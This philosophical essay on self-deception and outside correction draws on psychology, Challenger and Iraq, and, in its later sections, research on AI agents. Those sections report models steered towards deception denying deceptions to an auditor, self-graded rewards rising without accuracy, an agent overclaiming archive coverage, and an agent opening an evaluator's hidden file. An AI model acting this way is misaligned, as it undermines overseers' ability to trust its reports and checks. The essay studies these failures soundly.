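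Feeling secure may not be enough to make people attend to their mistakes. In *Narcissism Is Associated With Blunted Error-Related Brain Activity*, Robins, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the brain's response to mistakes in groups of 144 and 50 students. The response was somewhat weaker in more narcissistic students, who tend to have an inflated opinion of their intelligence and leadership. Robins and colleagues think this is because narcissists are truly confident and dismiss their errors. But the correlation was only about 0.24, and the narcissists made no more mistakes than anyone else. An earlier study of 89 people also found a stronger response in some narcissists after they heard that they were doing badly.

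Confidence about a particular task doesn't always interfere with correcting mistakes. In Themanson's study, students who were more confident about the task had a stronger signal and performed better right after a mistake. But the students rated their confidence after 20 practice rounds, and the more confident ones were more accurate overall, so they had some evidence for their belief and didn't need to protect it.

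One can also reassure someone about her ability without denying her mistakes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe a study in which teachers returned essays by 12- and 13-year-olds with critical comments. When the teachers added a note expressing confidence in the student's ability, more students chose to revise their essays, and the revisions were better. A student could believe the note and still think her essay was bad, which she couldn't have done if she had believed a teacher who called the essay excellent.

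Researchers could compare the two kinds of security directly by asking some teachers to write about their families and others to write about how well they teach, then showing both groups their pupils' results. Steele's theory implies that the first group would usually be more willing to accept bad results. It also implies that the exercise would do little for a teacher who cared only about her method, because she would have nothing else to write about.

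## Correction by other people and separate evaluators

Other people often know the truth about a self-deceiver. Ellen's biology teacher, for example, can see that she is failing, because he has her marks and his self-esteem doesn't depend on her being good at biology. He could quickly correct her if she stayed to listen. But friends may keep quiet or share the flattering belief, and even a good judge can't help a person who sees no reason to believe him.

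### Friends as referees

Rorty (1994), in *User-Friendly Self-Deception*, points out that people seldom deceive themselves alone. Friends who notice usually keep a tactful silence, which a self-deceiver can take for agreement. She can also choose surroundings that distract her. Rorty imagines a gambler who doesn't want to notice her lover's interest in other people, so she meets him at the race track rather than the disco. People can also copy self-deceptive habits from others. Parents who fear for their health may ignore their ailments, and their children may learn to do the same without sharing the fear.

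Rorty concludes that the wisest course is to be very careful about the company we keep. We need friends who will criticise our favourite illusions, and not charming people who would mislead us, but she recognises that self-deception stops us from telling them apart. Florence Foster Jenkins may well have thought that her flatterers were the people with taste. Rorty leaves the solution partly to luck, since someone who happens to enjoy blunt people, or to dislike hypocrisy, will already have some honest friends.

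Galeotti's proposal relies less on luck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can bind themselves in advance to a community they authorise to referee their beliefs, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. In September, Ellen could ask a friend to open her marks all year and tell her the truth about them. She has no bad marks to explain away yet, so she has little reason to avoid this arrangement. But in November she could still hurry away from her friend, as she does from her teacher. The arrangement would bind her more tightly if the friend could act without her consent, for instance by telling her parents that she needs a tutor.

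Asking more friends helps only if they form their opinions separately. Suppose five friends each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about whether Ellen is failing. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five rely on what Ellen has told them, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will be no more reliable than a single friend.

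### Groups that deceive themselves

Friends may also want to believe the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman with cancer and a loving friend who both deceive themselves about her chances of recovery. Each one's optimism reassures the other. A larger group can reassure all its members in this way while sheltering them from contrary evidence. If they never meet any, they are simply mistaken rather than self-deceived.

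An organisation can act on a false belief that many of its members don't hold. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on a cold morning in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. NASA already had data suggesting the O-rings were unsafe at certain temperatures. Robert Trivers, who also argued that self-deception helps people deceive others, blamed what he called organisational self-deception. In his account, NASA had strong incentives to think the risk was small, and its Safety Unit mishandled and misrepresented the data. Some people at NASA did not believe the O-rings were safe, but the decision-makers treated them and their evidence in a biased way. Trivers compares the people running NASA to the conscious part of a mind, and the places where the evidence ended up to parts of it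 that consciousness can't reach.

It is hard to be sure that this was self-deception. The managers may have understood the risk and gambled with other people's lives, or they may never have heard the warnings. But on any of these explanations, some people at NASA knew the truth, so the decision-makers only needed to hear them and take them seriously. The Safety Unit should have made sure that happened. It was a separate office, but it belonged to the organisation whose work it was checking, and it apparently had the same reasons to want good news.

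Galeotti (2020), in *Political Self-Deception revisited*, explains how a government can deceive itself even if different people take the steps. Advisers who want to please a leader look for evidence supporting the leader's preferred plan. Other members of the group treat the advisers' conviction as further evidence, and those with doubts keep quiet because their careers depend on the leader. Galeotti applies this account to American and British leaders' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Rorty thinks a President's Cabinet can similarly agree on memoranda stronger than any member would have accepted alone.

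### Umpires and opponents

Galeotti recommends that governments appoint an umpire who doesn't depend on the leader or share his wishes. Moore (2020), in *Reality check*, doubts that impartiality is enough. Evidence in politics is usually incomplete, and people have to decide how much of it they need before they act, which depends on how bad they think a mistake would be. Two unemotional surveyors with no stake in a ship might agree that it has a 1 in 50 chance of sinking and still disagree about whether it's safe.

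The surveyors could avoid part of this problem by reporting the figure and letting someone else decide what to do about it. But Moore thinks values also affect which evidence people look for, so he would rather bring in people with different wishes. Each would look for facts that the others had a motive to overlook. Even someone who was deceiving himself might help by stubbornly defending an unpopular view and making the majority examine its own.

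Galeotti replies that an umpire only has to be free of the particular wish that is distorting the group's judgement, not of all values and emotions. Friends are often free of it in this way when they see through somebody's self-deception. She also doubts that opposing biases will correct each other. The research Moore relies on found that diverse groups reason well when their members all want the best answer, but a leader's advisers may care more about keeping their jobs. For the same reason, she fears that a devil's advocate inside the group would soon think like everybody else.

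Galeotti seems right about groups with a powerful leader, but Moore's idea may work better for an individual. Butler advised people to imagine what an enemy would accuse them of. Moore's approach would be to ask a real enemy, who would look harder for faults than a friend would. An enemy may also invent faults, so the person would still need somebody fair to judge the accusations.

People in power have a further reason to dismiss outsiders, who lack their secret information. Moore recounts that in 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, warned Henry Kissinger that once he had access to such information, he would keep wondering what other people would advise if they knew what he knew, and would eventually stop listening to them. Everyone also has private information about herself. Only Ellen knows how well she felt she was following a lesson, so she can always suppose that her teacher would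 think better of her if he knew it too.

### Whether a general warning is enough

If Ellen's friend points out a wrong answer, Ellen can look it up. But the friend might say only that Ellen's reasoning about her own abilities has usually been faulty. This is higher-order evidence, because it is about her reasoning rather than her knowledge of biology. She has no specific step to check, because nobody has identified a faulty one.

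*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) examines a similar case involving an AI agent. The agent reads the code of a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one have usually been defective, although it finds no particular error. The warning is mistaken, but the agent can't know that. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but goes on believing it, a combination philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Elga avoided it only by holding his two opinions of himself at different times.

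Many philosophers think the agent should give up its belief. In their view, a credible warning removes the justification that the code provided, even if the warning is wrong. They worry that someone who kept her belief could argue that, since the belief is true and her evidence doesn't support it, her evidence must be misleading. She could dismiss every warning about her reliability in the same way, as a self-deceiver would like to do.

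Michael Titelbaum thinks the agent should reject the criticism instead. He holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so an agent that has reasoned soundly should not conclude that it hasn't. Other philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think the agent may keep its belief and also accept the criticism, because the code can justify its conclusion while the warning justifies its mistaken doubt.

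Titelbaum may be right, but his answer is of little help to Ellen. To follow it, she would have to know whether her reasoning was sound, which is what her friend has questioned. Both Ellen and a student who really was good at biology would decide they could ignore the warning.

Lasonen-Aarnio's view is more useful in practice because she also asks which ways of responding to warnings usually turn out well. She criticises people who keep their beliefs whatever a credible critic says, even when a particular belief is justified, because the critic is usually right. Giving way only when the critic is right would be better still, but she thinks people can't normally do this because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect. Deference therefore seems to be the best policy, though Agolli argues that it might not be for some AI agents.

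### When a reliable check is wrong

Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that an evaluator has warned against. The reasoning was unsound in 900 cases and sound in 100. The agent scores 1 point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses 1 for keeping an unsound one, and scores nothing for giving one up. Keeping them all scores 100 − 900 = −800, while giving them all up scores 0, so an agent that can't tell which are sound should defer to the evaluator.

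Suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as its confidence level, that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and only 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions that come with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50, which is better than deferring.

The agent also checks whether its own conclusions are justified. This self-check can't detect the signal and relies on a different clue, such as a fallible test of one step in the reasoning. The table shows how the 1,000 cases divide.

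| Signal | Self-check | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-check is right in 920 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But the agent has already given up every conclusion that came without the signal, so if it also follows the self-check, the only change is that it gives up the 101 conclusions in the second row. The self-check wrongly rejects 57 of those, and the agent's score falls from 50 to 37.

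Most of the self-check's correct verdicts come in cases where the agent would have dropped the conclusion anyway. The check can overrule the agent only when the signal is present, and the signal usually indicates sound reasoning. A check's overall accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often it is right when it would overrule someone.

This argument helps Ellen very little, because it depends on a good signal. Unsound conclusions outnumber sound ones by nine to one here, so to beat deference on its own, the signal has to be more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound. In Agolli's example it is 19 times as likely. But Ellen feels confident because she wants to be good at biology, and she would probably feel much the same if she weren't. If her confidence were present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 450 of the 900 unsound ones, she would score −355 by trusting it,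 which is much worse than she would do by deferring to her friend.

Agolli doesn't claim that any existing AI system has a signal of the required kind, though some research suggests that some might. Orgad and colleagues tried to identify language models' wrong answers from the models' internal states. For one model, their method scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 when they asked the model whether its answer was true. So the model contained information about its errors that wasn't reflected in its own assessment. But the study measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. It also doesn't show that the model used the information to decide which answers to keep after a warning.

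### Why agreement is a poor goal

Developers might try to avoid such conflicts by rewarding an agent whenever its conclusions and its self-check agree. Agolli objects that this could make either the conclusions or the self-check worse. In one example, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the self-check correctly flags the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. This agent should accept the criticism, and the agent that found the software flaw shouldn't have to, even though both disagree with their self-checks in the same way.

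Counting how often an agent disagrees with its self-check doesn't show whether it should obey the check. Suppose two agents each face 1,000 conclusions that carry a warning, of which 100 are sound. Each agent keeps 140, and each has a self-check that rejects everything. The first agent's 140 include 95 sound conclusions, and the second's include 45. If the score is the number of sound conclusions kept minus the number of unsound ones kept, obeying the self-check would lower the first agent's score from 50 to 0 and raise the second's from −50 to 0. Someone who saw only what each agent kept and what its self-check rejected couldn't tell which agent would benefit from obeying.

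An agent rewarded for agreement might improve its reasoning, but it might equally learn to approve whatever it had already concluded. Agolli cites research by Africa and Ting in which language models' own grades determined their rewards, and the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy. A leader who rewards advisers for agreeing with him runs the same risk, since he may get better plans or only advisers who voice fewer objections. Huang and colleagues found the opposite problem when models reviewed their answers without outside feedback. The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones.

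### Criticism as a reason to investigate

Agolli proposes that the agent should respond to criticism by checking its conclusion, without deciding in advance whether to keep it. Suppose the agent wants to report the 140 conclusions it has kept. It gains 1 point for each sound conclusion it reports and loses 1 for each unsound one. It can first investigate a conclusion, which deducts 0.2 points and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. It then withholds the conclusions it finds unsound.

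| What the agent does before reporting | Score |
|---|---|
| Reports all 140 without investigating | 50 |
| Withholds the 101 that its self-check rejects | 37 |
| Investigates all 140 | 67 |
| Investigates only the 101 that its self-check rejects | 73.8 |

The agent does best when it uses the criticism to decide where to look. Most of the 101 conclusions the self-check disputes are sound, but 44 are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves.

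Agolli proposes that a self-check should be able to make an agent withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves results among the conclusions the agent would otherwise keep. An investigation should also examine the disputed step, since repeating the original method might only repeat the mistake. Meanwhile, the agent can report that its finding is disputed and put off anything irreversible. Clifford's shipowner, for example, could have kept his ship in port until a surveyor had inspected it.

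In Agolli's example, a self-deceiver who investigates his own belief may become more confident in it, even though investigating is easy and always reveals the truth. When a criticism is about him, someone else should check it.

### Software agents that grade their own work

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared language models' judgements of their own honesty with those of a separate auditor. The models competed for contracts by describing their services to a client, and each had a private profile of its true abilities. After a session, the models revised their strategies. The researchers steered some towards honesty and some towards deception, and gave others no guidance. The auditor, another language model, could check the models' claims against their private profiles.

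With no guidance or with guidance towards honesty, the models acknowledged every deception that the auditor found. When steered towards deception, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged only 67 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 70 per cent. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception and suggest that the models had come to treat their false claims as legitimate strategy. But a model that has adopted misleading others as a strategy may also mislead whoever asks about its conduct, which would be ordinary lying. On either explanation, the auditor could catch the false claims because it had the profiles and wasn't competing for a contract. It recorded them but did not correct the bids.

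*Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes an experiment in which a separate evaluator also affected the work itself. The task was to collect everything in an archive without knowing beforehand how much it held. A single agent that judged its own progress reported complete coverage when it had found only 15.9 per cent of the items. Xie calls this "denominator blindness", because the agent counted what it had found but badly underestimated the total. Nothing suggests that the agent wanted to think well of itself, so it was overconfident rather than self-deceived.

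Xie's system divides the job between two agents. An evaluator first estimates how many items there are, using outside sources such as a website's own index, and writes a program to measure coverage. A planner then writes a program to collect the items. After each round, the evaluator reports what is missing to the planner and can revise its estimate of the total. Neither agent can see the other's code. If they could, the evaluator might count only the items listed on the contents pages the planner was using, and the planner might stop at the evaluator's estimate of, say, 110 items.

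With this system, the agents found 98.8 per cent of the items and judged their own coverage accurately. That is a large improvement, but the full system added a second agent, a changing estimate of the total and the hidden code, so the two figures don't show how much each contributed. The separation was also easy to break, because at first Xie only gave the evaluator's program a hidden file name. In a later experiment, an agent found and opened the file. Xie then moved the two agents into separate workspaces.

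The later version also lets agents leave notes for future runs. In a task that involved listing Nvidia's desktop graphics cards, three runs that started from the same notes all produced an estimate of 266 cards. Xie suggests that the notes made the evaluators more accurate. They may have, but the total ranged from 265 to 411 across the experiment's conditions, and evaluators that have read the same notes can easily make the same mistake.
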